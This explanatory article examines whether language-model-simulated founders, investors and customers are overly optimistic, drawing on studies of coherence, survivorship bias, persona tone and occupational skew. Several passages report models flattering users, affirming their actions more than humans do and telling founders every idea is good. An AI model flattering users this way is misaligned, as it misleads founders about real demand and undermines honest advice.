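# Optimism and missing failure history in founders and investors simulated by language models

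## What simulated founders and investors are, and what overrating means

A simulated founder is a large language model answering questions as if it had started a company. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to act as assistants. Researchers and companies also simulate investors and customers this way, because real ones are slow to recruit and expensive to interview. A common worry is that the simulated people are too hopeful about business ideas, which can mean several things.

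The simulation starts with a persona, a description of a person that the user puts in the prompt. For example, a user might write, "You are Marta, 34, a former logistics manager. Eight months ago you founded a company that sells route-planning software to small bakeries. You have two paying customers and savings for another year." The user then asks what odds Marta gives the company of still trading in five years. The model has no record of Marta, so it produces the words that its training makes likely after such a description. It fills in whatever the description leaves open, such as her temper, other past jobs and experience of the bakery trade, in the same way. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a description conveys more than its literal content. A stated ethnicity may pull the answers towards what people of that ethnicity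 say, or towards blog posts about ethnicity.

Longer personas leave the model less to fill in. In a project described by Anthis and colleagues, a model simulated 1,052 Americans, each from the transcript of a long interview with that person. The simulations predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as well as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Commercial platforms usually work from less information about each person. For *Synthetic Founders*, Teutloff (2025) used one such platform, Synthetic Users, to build personas and compare them with founders interviewed in person. Teutloff set each simulated founder's venture stage, resources and entrepreneurial experience, and each simulated investor's investment thesis, preferred stage and tolerance for risk. The platform then routed the questions among several models and gave those models market reports.

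Founders use such personas to try out an idea before spending money on it, and sometimes show the results to investors as evidence of demand. Investors can have a model read business plans and separate promising ones from hopeless ones, with or without a persona. Social scientists use simulated people to pilot experiments. Anthis and colleagues think the method is good enough for such exploratory work, where missing an interesting possibility is worse than a false alarm.

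### Accuracy, fidelity and coherence

Suppose the simulated Marta answers 80%. Whether that is too high depends on the yardstick.

*Accuracy* compares answers with what later happens to the ventures. The comparison needs many companies, because one company's outcome can't show whether an 80% forecast was right. It starts from the base rate, the share of all comparable cases that turn out a given way. If 100 of 1,000 startups succeed, the base rate of success is 10%. Suppose a model picks 250 of these startups as future successes, and 50 of those succeed. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeeded, is 50/250, or 20%. Its recall, the share of all successes that it picked, is 50/100, or 50%. Dividing recall by precision cancels the 50 correct picks and leaves predicted successes over actual successes, 250/100, or 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts too many successes, and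 a ratio below 1 means it predicts too few.

The ratio measures only hopefulness. A model that named 100 startups at random would score a perfect 1, even though only about 10 of its picks would be right. The model with 250 picks is far too hopeful, but its picks still succeed at twice the base rate.

*Fidelity* is how closely the answers match what real people in the same position say or do. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 articles, cites a 2024 study in which AI ratings of business plans correlated with those of experienced venture capitalists and angel investors. This suggests that the AI and the investors ranked the plans similarly, but it is little evidence about overrating, because adding two points to every AI rating would leave the correlation unchanged. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, in social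 science more broadly, effects in simulated experiments correlate moderately to strongly with those in human experiments but are larger on average.

Some tests fall between the two yardsticks. Lu and colleagues also cite a study in which AI evaluations distinguished ventures that later raised money from those that did not. This tests accuracy because raising money is a later event, but that event reflects other investors' opinions, so a model that shared their enthusiasms would pass.

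*Coherence* means only that the model's own probabilities fit together. The simplest rule, one of those in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%, which add up to only 85%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) treats such probabilities as prices. Someone could pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the startup succeeds and 15 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails, and be certain of collecting a dollar after spending 85 cents.

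Checking coherence doesn't require waiting five years for the outcome, but it shows only that two answers contradict each other, not which one is wrong. Cho and Koshiyama take the success estimate, subtract the success rate implied by the failure estimate, and read a positive result as optimism. In their example, a success estimate of 70 and a failure estimate of 15 give 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimism. But the same estimates could come from a model that judges success correctly and rates failure 15 points too low, which most people would call optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama do split the score into a success part and a failure part, which narrows the question but doesn't settle it. Calling an incoherent model optimistic requires evidence beyond its two answers.

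Incoherence is still a useful warning that a model's probabilities may be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions whose true probabilities were known exactly. Within each model, less coherent answers tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is only a tendency, and the models that forecast stock market events in *Dutch Books for Language Models* differed more in coherence than in accuracy.

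The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence from accuracy, which he called "correspondence", in human judgment. According to Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, Hammond wanted researchers to accept both. His scheme doesn't include fidelity, because copying a person is a different task from judging well.

Marta's case shows how much the verdict can depend on the yardstick. Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies like Marta's last five years, and that the real founders of such companies give themselves an 80% chance on average. If the simulated Marta answers 80% for survival and 20% for closure, the answers are coherent and faithful, but the survival forecast is twice as high as it should be. If the model answers 40% and 60%, the forecast is accurate but unfaithful, since few real founders rate their chances that low. If it answers 40% for survival but 35% for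 closure, the survival estimate is accurate, but the two answers are incoherent because they don't add up to 100%.

So how a simulation should be judged depends on its use. An investor sorting pitches needs accurate assessments, while a social scientist studying founders needs a simulation that reproduces founders' hopes, even mistaken ones. Anthis and colleagues give the example that if English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people must reproduce the mistake. A founder testing an idea on simulated customers also needs fidelity, in this case to what customers would do with their money, and a model that flatters the founder will misrepresent that. Lu and colleagues cite a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also cite interviews suggesting that founders' assumptions shape their questions to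 a model, whose answers then reinforce those assumptions.

### How optimistic real founders are

Fidelity is a difficult standard because real founders are not sober judges of their own prospects. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) analysed a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting a firm and some by buying one. The owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

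| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds (out of 10) | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Gave 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies summarised by Cooper and colleagues had found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. These figures are only loosely comparable with the owners' estimates, because the survey didn't define "succeeding" and the figures include businesses sold at a profit. But the gap between the table's two columns shows overrating without any outside data. About 68% of the owners thought their own odds were better than those of similar businesses and 5% thought they were worse, and a broad cross-section of owners cannot have odds that much better than businesses like their own.

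The owners' optimism also had little to do with how prepared they were. Nine facts about the owner and the firm, including education, earlier business ownership and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds the owners gave themselves. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it, and everyone in the sample already owned a business. The survey therefore cannot serve as a benchmark for a persona who is still deciding whether to quit a job.

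For personas who have decided, it gives a fairly specific target of about 8 out of 10 for one's own firm and about 6 for similar firms. A model that gave 8 for both would reproduce the owners' general optimism but not their tendency to rate their own firms above similar ones. Nearly half of these owners were in retail, so the target may not fit founders of venture-funded software companies.

People answering a survey have no money at stake. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants choose, for real money, whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. Entrants were ranked by skill in some rounds and by chance in others. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, as one would expect if they overrated themselves against their rivals. The gap grew when participants had volunteered knowing that skill would count, apparently because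 they overlooked that their rivals had volunteered on the same terms. Grieco and Hogarth also found this neglect of the competition in their own experiment, but they argue that people enter because they like uncertain gambles in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence plays no part. If they are right, a simulated founder could enter a crowded market just as real founders do without giving inflated odds, so tests of stated odds cannot replace tests of decisions.

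### How failure goes missing

People may misjudge business prospects partly because they see too few failures. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) notes that the companies we can observe today are survivors, and that books and the business press focus on the successful ones. People who learn from this sample become too optimistic and also draw the wrong lessons about what works.

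In an invented example, a hundred companies bet everything on one product; half earn 20%, and the other half lose 20% and close. Another hundred spread their bets and all break even. Both groups average a zero return, but ten years later an observer finds fifty bold companies earning 20% and a hundred cautious ones earning nothing, and concludes that boldness raises returns. Krakovsky (2004), in an account of this research for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over sceptics, and Denrell reflected that failing spectacularly takes the same qualities. Denrell also told Krakovsky that people call the same conduct visionary if it works and reckless if it fails.

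Language models learn from the kind of record that Denrell describes, so their training text may leave out failures. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating whole populations, states that simulated people inherit the gaps in their model's training text. Its examples are populations who appear little in that text, and founders who closed their companies and never wrote about it would be another. It is hard to say how large this gap is for startups, since the web also holds post-mortems by failed founders and many articles on how many startups fail. A model may well have learned the failure rate without seeing many accounts of individual failures.

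Failure can also be absent from the persona. Marta's description doesn't mention an earlier bankruptcy, or the two rival firms that sold software to bakeries and folded. The model could invent such a past, but nothing in the description specifically prompts it to. Teutloff writes of the "absence of lived history" in simulated founders. None of the four types that Teutloff lists (technical founders, serial entrepreneurs, non-technical co-founders and first-time founders short of resources) is defined by a failed venture. This gap is the easiest to close, since the user can add failures to the description.

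Alternatively, the training text, the persona or both may include failure, but the model gives it too little weight. Cho and Koshiyama found that when a question stated the base rate, all 16 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeated it correctly. Repeating a number is easier than giving it enough weight against an appealing story about bakeries. One possible cause is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Anthis and colleagues argue that it gives assistants a positivity and a subservience that ordinary people lack. The effect may differ between models. When Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, their score moved towards optimism in some model families and away from it in others.

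To tell underweighted failure history from missing failure history, a researcher can run the same persona with and without a sentence about a past bankruptcy and compare the odds it gives. If the standard is accuracy, the difference should reflect how founders with a past bankruptcy have actually fared. If the standard is fidelity, it should reflect how much such founders lower their own estimates, which may be very little. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, the odds given by owners who had run a business before were not statistically different from those given by first-time owners, but the survey did not separate owners whose earlier business had failed from those whose business had done well.

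## Interviews and questionnaires with simulated people

Researchers can compare real and simulated founders by asking both the same questions. In December 2024 and January 2025, Teutloff interviewed 15 founders of early-stage companies about using AI to test demand for a product. In July 2025, Teutloff asked 30 simulated founders and 5 simulated investors on the Synthetic Users platform about the same topics, in adapted wording. AI tools for testing a market include simulated customers, so Teutloff was in effect asking the simulated founders about the method used to create them.

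Teutloff then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts and sorted them by who had raised them.

| Raised by | Theme | Real founders | Simulated founders and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Commitment | Only paying customers prove an idea | Only pre-orders, deposits or real effort from customers count |
| Both | Trust | How can anyone prove that the AI's information is true? | The tool's makers must explain its methods, data and biases plainly |
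| Both | Speed | Six months of work now takes six hours | Investors can check a company faster and more cheaply |
| Both, framed differently | Unusual cases | Averages may hide a few decisive contracts or niche groups | AI may miss customers' irrational sticking points |
| Both, framed differently | Stress | Talking to customers is intimidating | "Clean" data helps people manage their anxiety |
| Real founders only | Relationships | Early customers become advocates and sometimes backers | |
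| Real founders only | Radical ideas | AI would struggle to anticipate an Airbnb or a SpaceX | |
| Simulated people only | False positives | | Simulated users may amplify "polite lies" |
| Simulated people only | Past failures | | AI may miss the resistance of markets where earlier products failed |

### Warnings about false hope

The two themes that only the simulated people raised are both about false hope. They feared that carelessly designed simulated users would tell even more polite lies, which are praise from potential customers who don't want to disappoint the founder and have no intention of buying. They also warned that past failures can leave a market resistant to new products, and that AI may not detect this. Marta, the simulated founder who sells software to bakeries, could have this problem if two earlier suppliers had folded and taken the bakers' delivery records with them.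 The bakers might then refuse a third supplier, however good its product was.

In the paper's abstract, Teutloff merges the two warnings into a statement about AI itself, which "may overstate adoption potential by missing negative historical experiences". The interviews can't support that statement, because nobody in either group rated a business opportunity and Teutloff didn't measure anyone's optimism. A model can produce a warning that AI is too hopeful because its training text contains such warnings, whether or not its own forecasts are too hopeful. The warning is also about the market's history, not the founder's, so it doesn't show whether a simulated founder with a past bankruptcy would give that bankruptcy enough weight.

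At face value, the interviews suggest the opposite, since the simulated people brought up past failures and the real founders did not. This evidence is also weak, because Teutloff ran more than twice as many simulated interviews as real ones and doesn't report how many contained each theme. A theme may have come from only one or two transcripts. Language models can also pack more points into an answer, which makes them likely to raise some that people don't. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data, and found a median of four themes in the models' answers and one in people's. The models may also have repeated a familiar criticism, since Teutloff describes polite lies as one of the main drawbacks of traditional market research.

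Sorting the themes depended on judgement. In the methods section, Teutloff lists AI's role as a "psychological buffer" among the themes that only simulated people raised. In the results, it appears as a partial overlap, alongside a real founder's remark that talking to customers is intimidating. Both classifications are defensible, which is why studies of this kind often have a second person code the transcripts independently. Teutloff doesn't report a second coder.

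Teutloff interviewed no human investors, so there is nothing to compare the five simulated ones with. The prompts are available only on request, and Teutloff doesn't give the versions of the GPT, Claude and Llama models that the platform used. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) notes that simulated answers depend on the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so researchers have to establish the properties of a simulated sample separately for each procedure. Teutloff has also published a guide to the method for founders and investors and so has a stake in its reputation, though the paper does report the method's blind spots.

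Simulated interviewees can fairly easily match real ones on broad themes. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro describe a study by Kapania and colleagues in which 19 researchers recreated their own recent interview projects with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers were sceptical at first, then surprised to get similar stories. But over several turns of conversation, they found that the answers lacked depth and context.

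Teutloff's study shows that a commercial platform could, by mid-2025, produce simulated founders who voiced several of the concerns that real founders had. It also shows that the simulated founders can talk about failed predecessors and false demand, at least when the conversation is about the weaknesses of market research. The clearest hint of excess optimism is that none of them, by Teutloff's account, shared the real founders' doubt that AI could assess radically new markets. But that would be too much faith in AI tools rather than in a startup. To test the claim in the abstract, a researcher would have to describe the same product to both groups, with and without a history of failed predecessors, and ask how many customers would buy it.

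### Simulated users who finish every course

Questions about past behaviour can reveal missing failures more directly, because real people often admit to giving things up. In 2024, Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of the Nielsen Norman Group, a user research consultancy, compared simulated users' answers with three studies of real people. According to ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024), which quotes their article at length, they tested simulated users from Synthetic Users, the platform that Teutloff later used, and others that they had made with ChatGPT.

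ZURB, a design company, recounts that simulated users asked about online courses said they had finished every course they took, while real people gave answers such as "three out of seven" and explained what had got in the way, such as a change of job. Radical Product's *Why AI-generated synthetic users will lead you astray* similarly reports that a simulated user welcomed discussion forums as a chance to learn more and meet people from different backgrounds, while real users avoided them and called the interactions "contrived".

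Rosala and Moran suspected that the answer about forums came from the academic literature, which has a lot on the benefits of forums for online learning. If so, the model described what a good student should do. They also thought that models tend to give answers that please the user. They wrote that when people test a product idea on simulated users, "every idea is often seen as a good one". Either tendency would mislead a founder. A founder could reduce flattery by hiding which idea is their own, but that wouldn't lead a simulated customer to report abandoning a course.

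The courses are a small example of negative events going missing from a simulated person's history. The model gave the simulated users a past without any failures, although nothing in the reported answers suggests that they had been told to be diligent. If it did the same for a founder such as Marta, all her earlier ventures would have gone well unless her description included a failure. This is a guess, because the comparison included no founders.

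According to the newsletter Growth Designers, Rosala and Moran also found that ChatGPT "vastly outperformed most real people" in a tree test, which asks people to find items in a website's menu structure. Simulated customers who find things more easily than real ones may make a confusing product seem easy to use.

These results come from 2024 models and, as far as the published accounts show, from a few telling answers rather than counts. The Nielsen Norman Group also earns its income from research with real people, as Radical Product acknowledges. But Hugo Alves, a cofounder of Synthetic Users, conceded to Rosala and Moran that such tools should only supplement research with real people. When the group returned to the subject in August 2025, it reviewed three academic studies instead of repeating its own comparison, according to The Human2AI's *AI-simulated behavior in user research*.

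### Later comparisons

Studies with newer models have used other questions, but some found the same dutifulness. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether a model could predict people's choices from interviews with them. One question asked how they would respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels. When the model was wrong, it tended to choose talking things over and repairing the friendship, while the people chose to pull back or set a boundary. In another scenario, it chose solutions that met every obligation, while people picked a single practical option. A simulated customer with these habits might keep using a disappointing product long after a real customer would have stopped.

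Simulated interviewees are also unusually cooperative. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers rehearsed interviews with people simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Nine worried that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulty. One hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions because the answers already "covered everything". Another found that a simulated participant who was supposed to be hesitant began every answer with "um". These were the researchers' impressions, without matching human interviews, and a cooperative person can still be pessimistic. But the hesitant participant suggests that optimism may be difficult to correct by instruction, since a model told to be sceptical might do so just as mechanically.

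Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used GPT-4.1 to simulate participants in 12 design tests that companies had run with 3,431 real people. Participants looked at a screenshot, chose where to click to complete a task, and then answered questions, many of them about how intuitive or enjoyable the design was. Both real and simulated participants tended to give favourable ratings. The main difference was that the simulated ratings hardly changed from question to question. The most common simulated rating was always the highest or second highest, whereas real people's ratings were sometimes neutral or poor and sometimes almost unanimous. Simulated customers would mislead a founder with a weak product most, because they would rate it much like a good one.

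Not all the errors were optimistic. In some tests, the simulated people were less willing to recommend a product than the real ones were. Detailed personas and the newer GPT-5.2, with or without step-by-step reasoning, brought no substantial improvement. All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs tests with real users, so they have a commercial interest much like the Nielsen Norman Group's. However, their data came from real projects, and they report the results that don't fit a simple pattern of flattery.

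FishDog, a vendor in this market, describes a comparison on its blog in which simulated consumers of personal care products showed less positivity bias than real consumers and spread their ratings more widely. FishDog suggests that the method worked there because training text contains many consumer discussions of such products, and expects it to be less reliable for truly novel ones. Startups often sell novel products, so the result may not apply to them.

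The only account that concerns a new venture is an anecdote. A student writing for MIT Sloan EdTech's *Simulated Personas, Real Insights* (2025) tested a product called MindBuddy on simulated customers. Some praised features it didn't have, and a simulated survey suggested strong demand and willingness to pay. The student judged this too optimistic after comparing it with market reports and intuition. No sales figures were available to show whether the student was right.

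Giving models more of a real person's history has had mixed results. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarises a study in which Peng and colleagues gave models extensive information about individual people and compared the models' answers with those people's own on 164 outcomes. The simulations predicted those people's answers only slightly better than a generic persona did. So a simulated founder may answer much like a generic one even if its description includes every past failure.

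### Does the role of entrepreneur raise optimism?

If models fall back on a generic founder, that founder's level of optimism matters. Obschonka and Fisch (2025), in *From humans to machines*, gave ChatGPT more than 20 psychological questionnaires in October and November 2024. They used a short instruction, such as "please assume the role of an entrepreneur throughout". They ran each questionnaire 50 to 100 times in fresh chats with memory off, and did the same for the role of a manager. The main runs used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

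One of the questionnaires, which Obschonka and Fisch use to measure what they call "overoptimism", is a standard scale of general optimism. People rate how much they agree with statements about expecting good or bad things in their lives. Six of the statements are scored, each worth up to 4 points, for a maximum of 24. The scale doesn't compare people's expectations with what happens to them, so a high score indicates optimism but can't show that it is excessive.

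The entrepreneur came out as the most optimistic character in every comparison.

| Comparison | Average optimism scores (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| With and without a role | Entrepreneur 21.5, startup mentor 19.8, manager 19.7, no role 18.4 |
| Between occupations | Entrepreneur 20.7, teacher 17.9, artist 17.6, farmer 16.7, scientist 16.3, accountant 15.4 |

The startup mentor, a chatbot that advises founders without playing one, scored about the same as the manager, so the topic of startups alone doesn't explain the entrepreneur's score. ChatGPT scored about 3 points higher when playing an entrepreneur than with no role. Playing just any role doesn't have this effect, because all five of the other occupations scored below 18.4, although those scores came from separate runs.

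In the main comparison, the entrepreneur averaged 21.67 and the manager 18.23. These averages differ by 3.44, but Obschonka and Fisch report a difference of 2.44, and their effect size matches the smaller number. One of the printed figures must be wrong, but the entrepreneur is clearly more optimistic either way.

The entrepreneur role therefore raises optimism, at least in these 2024 models, and the pattern looks like a stereotype. The accountant is the least optimistic character and the entrepreneur the most, much as in popular fiction. The entrepreneur is also more narcissistic. ChatGPT's narcissism score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.11 without a role to 0.47 with it. The simulated entrepreneurs were also very alike. In all 50 runs they gave the highest possible score for passion about founding companies, which would be very unlikely in a group of 50 real entrepreneurs.

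This uniformity inflates the effect sizes. Obschonka and Fisch report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. The optimism gap between entrepreneur and manager has a *d* of 3.2, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The spread in the main comparison was less than one point, so even a modest gap would give a very large *d*. They acknowledge this and warn that the model's answers may not reflect the variety of real entrepreneurs.

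A stereotype can still be accurate on average, and real founders are optimistic too. Obschonka and Fisch's study can't show whether ChatGPT exaggerates their optimism, because they didn't test any people. They describe the simulated profile as similar to that of an average human entrepreneur, but the similarity is in which traits are high and which are low. A model can reproduce that pattern and still get the levels wrong. Lewis and Sauro describe an experiment in which 2,000 GPT-4 personas completed a personality questionnaire. The answers correlated highly with people's and had the expected structure, but their averages deviated significantly from the human ones. Published human norms don't solve this problem. *MindShift* (2025), which adapted a clinical personality test for language models, scored them against a population of other models because their averages differed so fundamentally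 from people's.

The role increased fear of failure as well as optimism. The entrepreneur's fear averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale, against 2.7 for the manager, with the largest gap on worries about personal finances. That doesn't fit a character who simply ignores the possibility of failure. Part of the gap may come from the questions, though, which ask about funding a venture and the potential of its idea. A manager without a venture has less to fear on both counts.

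The entrepreneur also wasn't consistently more certain than the manager. Obschonka and Fisch asked for ranges of years for events such as the peak of the world's population, and treated a narrower range as a sign of overconfidence. The entrepreneur's and manager's ranges didn't differ significantly on seven of the ten questions, and the entrepreneur's were wider on two of the other three. All the questions were about nature or society, so they don't measure how sure the entrepreneur would be about a company.

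The optimism scale has the same limitation, since a person can expect good things in life without giving a weak startup good odds. Obschonka and Fisch add that ChatGPT might have learned how entrepreneurs are supposed to score on such questionnaires and still not give advice that matches those scores. A simulated founder could score 21 out of 24 on the optimism scale and then quote the failure rate for startups when asked about a bakery-software company with two paying customers.

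## Measurements of tone in generated personas and conversations

Several research groups have had models write life stories or conversations instead of answering questionnaires, and used software to rate how positive the wording is. Software can rate hundreds of thousands of sentences by the same rule, so some of these studies are far larger than the interview studies. But they measure tone, which is only loosely related to what a person expects to happen.

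### How a sentiment score is computed

A common tool is VADER, a free program designed for social media posts. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words and symbols from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The developers kept about 7,500, leaving out neutral words and those on which the raters disagreed widely. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Words that aren't on the list add nothing to the score.

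Suppose a user asks Marta, the simulated founder with the bakery software, for the odds that her company will last five years. She answers, "I'd say 10%, and the team is great." Only "great" is on the list, so the sum is its value, 3.1. Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* converts a sum *s* into a score between −1 and +1 with the formula *s*/√(*s*² + 15). Marta's score is 3.1/√(9.61 + 15), or 0.62. VADER's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as a typical threshold for positive text, so her answer counts as positive.

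If Marta had said 90%, the score would still be 0.62, because the program doesn't factor in the number. "I'd say 90%, and the team is horrible" scores −0.54, even though it is a much more hopeful forecast than the one she gave.

The program also multiplies a word's value by −0.74 if "not" comes shortly before it, and by 1.5 if the word comes after "but". "I'd say 10%, but the team is great" therefore scores 0.77, more than the same sentence with "and".

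VADER adds values up instead of averaging them, so longer texts tend to score further from zero. If Marta also said that the product is good, the sum would rise to 5.0 and the score to 0.79. This matters when the texts being compared differ in length.

### Personas that grow more cheerful with detail

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open-weight models to generate about a million personas of Americans. The personas came in four tiers, each leaving more of the writing to the model. The first contained only demographic facts taken from census statistics. The model added further factual details in the second tier and attitudes in the third, and it wrote a free-form description of the person in the fourth.

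TextBlob, another program that scores wording, rated the personas as more positive the more the model wrote. The descriptions lacked words for hardship, so a founder who asks a model to write Marta's biography will probably get one that doesn't include a bankruptcy.

Li and colleagues compared the tiers with each other but not with human texts, so their scores can't show how much of the cheerfulness is excessive. Some rise in tone is expected, because a line of census facts has almost no emotional words to score. Nearly any prose biography would sound warmer, including one that a real person wrote.

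They did compare the personas' choices with reality. In a simulated US presidential election, personas with a lot of model-written detail voted Democratic in every state, a wider sweep than Ronald Reagan's 1984 landslide, in which he lost Minnesota. The personas also preferred a more expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one. A founder selling green products at a premium could easily mistake this preference for real customer demand.

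It isn't clear that the cheerful tone caused these choices. Voting Democratic is not a form of optimism, and personas with progressive attitudes will vote that way whatever their tone. Tone, attitudes and length all changed from tier to tier, so the comparison can't separate their effects. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead, which suggests that the political direction depends on the model.

Li and colleagues also report, in a single sentence, that prompts asking for neutrality made no substantial difference to how well the simulations performed. This result doesn't show whether such prompts would make the personas sound less cheerful. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* is a position paper that calls for a systematic science of persona generation but doesn't offer a corrected method. One alternative is to build personas from real people's records.

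### Chatrooms with little disagreement

To tell whether models sound too positive, researchers need human texts for comparison. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models simulate 4,400 group chats. The model made up a role for each participant, such as a 34-year-old marketing coordinator in a suburb, or took one from a set of human-written descriptions. The participants took turns writing two or three sentences on a topic, or stayed silent if they had nothing to add.

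The simulated chats had more positive VADER scores than two large collections of human chats. The simulated participants also used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and more words about achievement, power and reward. OpenAI's o3 was a partial exception, because its tone didn't differ significantly from that of one of the human collections. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, the two models trained to reason step by step before answering, sounded less positive than the other six. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and such reasoning has since become common, so the gap between simulated and human chats may have narrowed.

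Bian and colleagues also tested groups of up to 32 participants with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The tone grew steadily more positive once groups had more than five. They suggest that participants amplify each other's agreeable messages. If larger models behave the same way, a founder who replaces one-to-one interviews with a large simulated focus group would hear more enthusiasm about the same product.

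The human chats were an imperfect comparison because both collections came from paid crowd workers talking to strangers. In one, they got to know each other while playing characters from short descriptions, and in the other they discussed articles they had just read. Such workers are probably politer than colleagues arguing about a budget, so the models may differ even more from people in tense situations. The simulated chats had no conflict of interest either, as Bian and colleagues point out, so they are a poor guide to how a simulated investor would negotiate.

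Message length could have exaggerated the gap in VADER scores, which tend to grow with the number of emotional words. The prompt asked the models for two or three sentences per message. Bian and colleagues don't describe any correction for length, but they measured disagreement words as a share of all words, so length can't explain the shortage of those.

### Too many professionals

The roles the models invented were idealised too. The prompt asked for "ordinary" people who followed the real distribution of society. Bian and colleagues sorted the roles by occupation and compared them with world employment in 2023.

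| Occupation | Share of world employment | Share of roles written by the models | Share of job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

Elementary workers do routine jobs such as cleaning and delivering messages. Another language model sorted the roles, and its labels matched human judgements on 83 of the 100 roles that Bian and colleagues checked. Errors at that rate are too few to explain gaps this large.

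World employment is a strict standard for comparison, however. The prompt was in English and named no country, and a marketing coordinator in a suburb suggests a rich country, where far fewer people farm and more have professional jobs. Still, the models left out much of the world when asked for a realistic range of people.

This could make a business look better than it is even if every simulated person answered realistically. Professionals and managers tend to have more money to spend than cleaners and farm workers. A founder who asks a model to invent a hundred potential customers may therefore get a richer group than the product's real market, and overestimate how many people could afford it.

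### Two possible sources

Bian and colleagues suggest that the surplus of professionals comes from training text. They counted how often various jobs are mentioned in the Google Books collection (the table's last column). Professionals appear about five times as often as their share of employment would suggest, and farm workers hardly appear. The models' roles also overrepresent professionals and underrepresent farm workers.

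The resemblance makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Google Books is only a proxy for the models' training text. The models' shares of professionals also range from 27% to 62%, a spread that a single set of book counts can't explain. The counts also don't measure tone, since a novel about a ruined lawyer adds to the mentions of lawyers just as a cheerful one does.

To investigate the positive tone, Bian and colleagues looked at preference datasets, which are collections of language model answers with ratings that developers use in post-training. They split the answers in two widely used datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback, at the midpoint of the rating scale. In both, the highly rated answers sounded more positive on average than the others, and the gap was larger in PRISM. A model that learns to produce highly rated answers might also learn their positive tone.

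Tone may not explain the ratings, though. An answer that begins with "unfortunately" and declines to help is likely to get a low rating because it is useless, and a low sentiment score because of its wording. The split also mixes answers to different questions. A better test would compare two equally helpful answers to the same question that differed in warmth. UltraFeedback's ratings are "AI feedback", according to its full title, so of the two datasets only PRISM can show what people prefer.

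Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for both sources is correlational. The o3 results also complicate the second explanation, because o3 went through post-training too but came close to the human tone. A more direct test would measure a model's tone before and after post-training. Cho and Koshiyama made this comparison for probabilities, with mixed results.

### Fewer mentions of failure

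The most direct evidence that simulated people speak less of failure comes from Bangladesh. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-5, to answer 100 questions about politics, religion and gender, written by a sociologist. The models answered as members of eight Bangladeshi groups, such as women, Hindus and supporters of each of the two main parties. Real Bangladeshis who identified with those groups answered the same questions. "Low-resource" means that models have had relatively little text from the place or in its language to learn from.

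Prama and colleagues scored the answers with labMT, a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the real people's 5.60. The models used "failure", "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often than the real people, and "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often. Longer answers tend to get higher scores with VADER, but they don't automatically do so with labMT because its score is an average.

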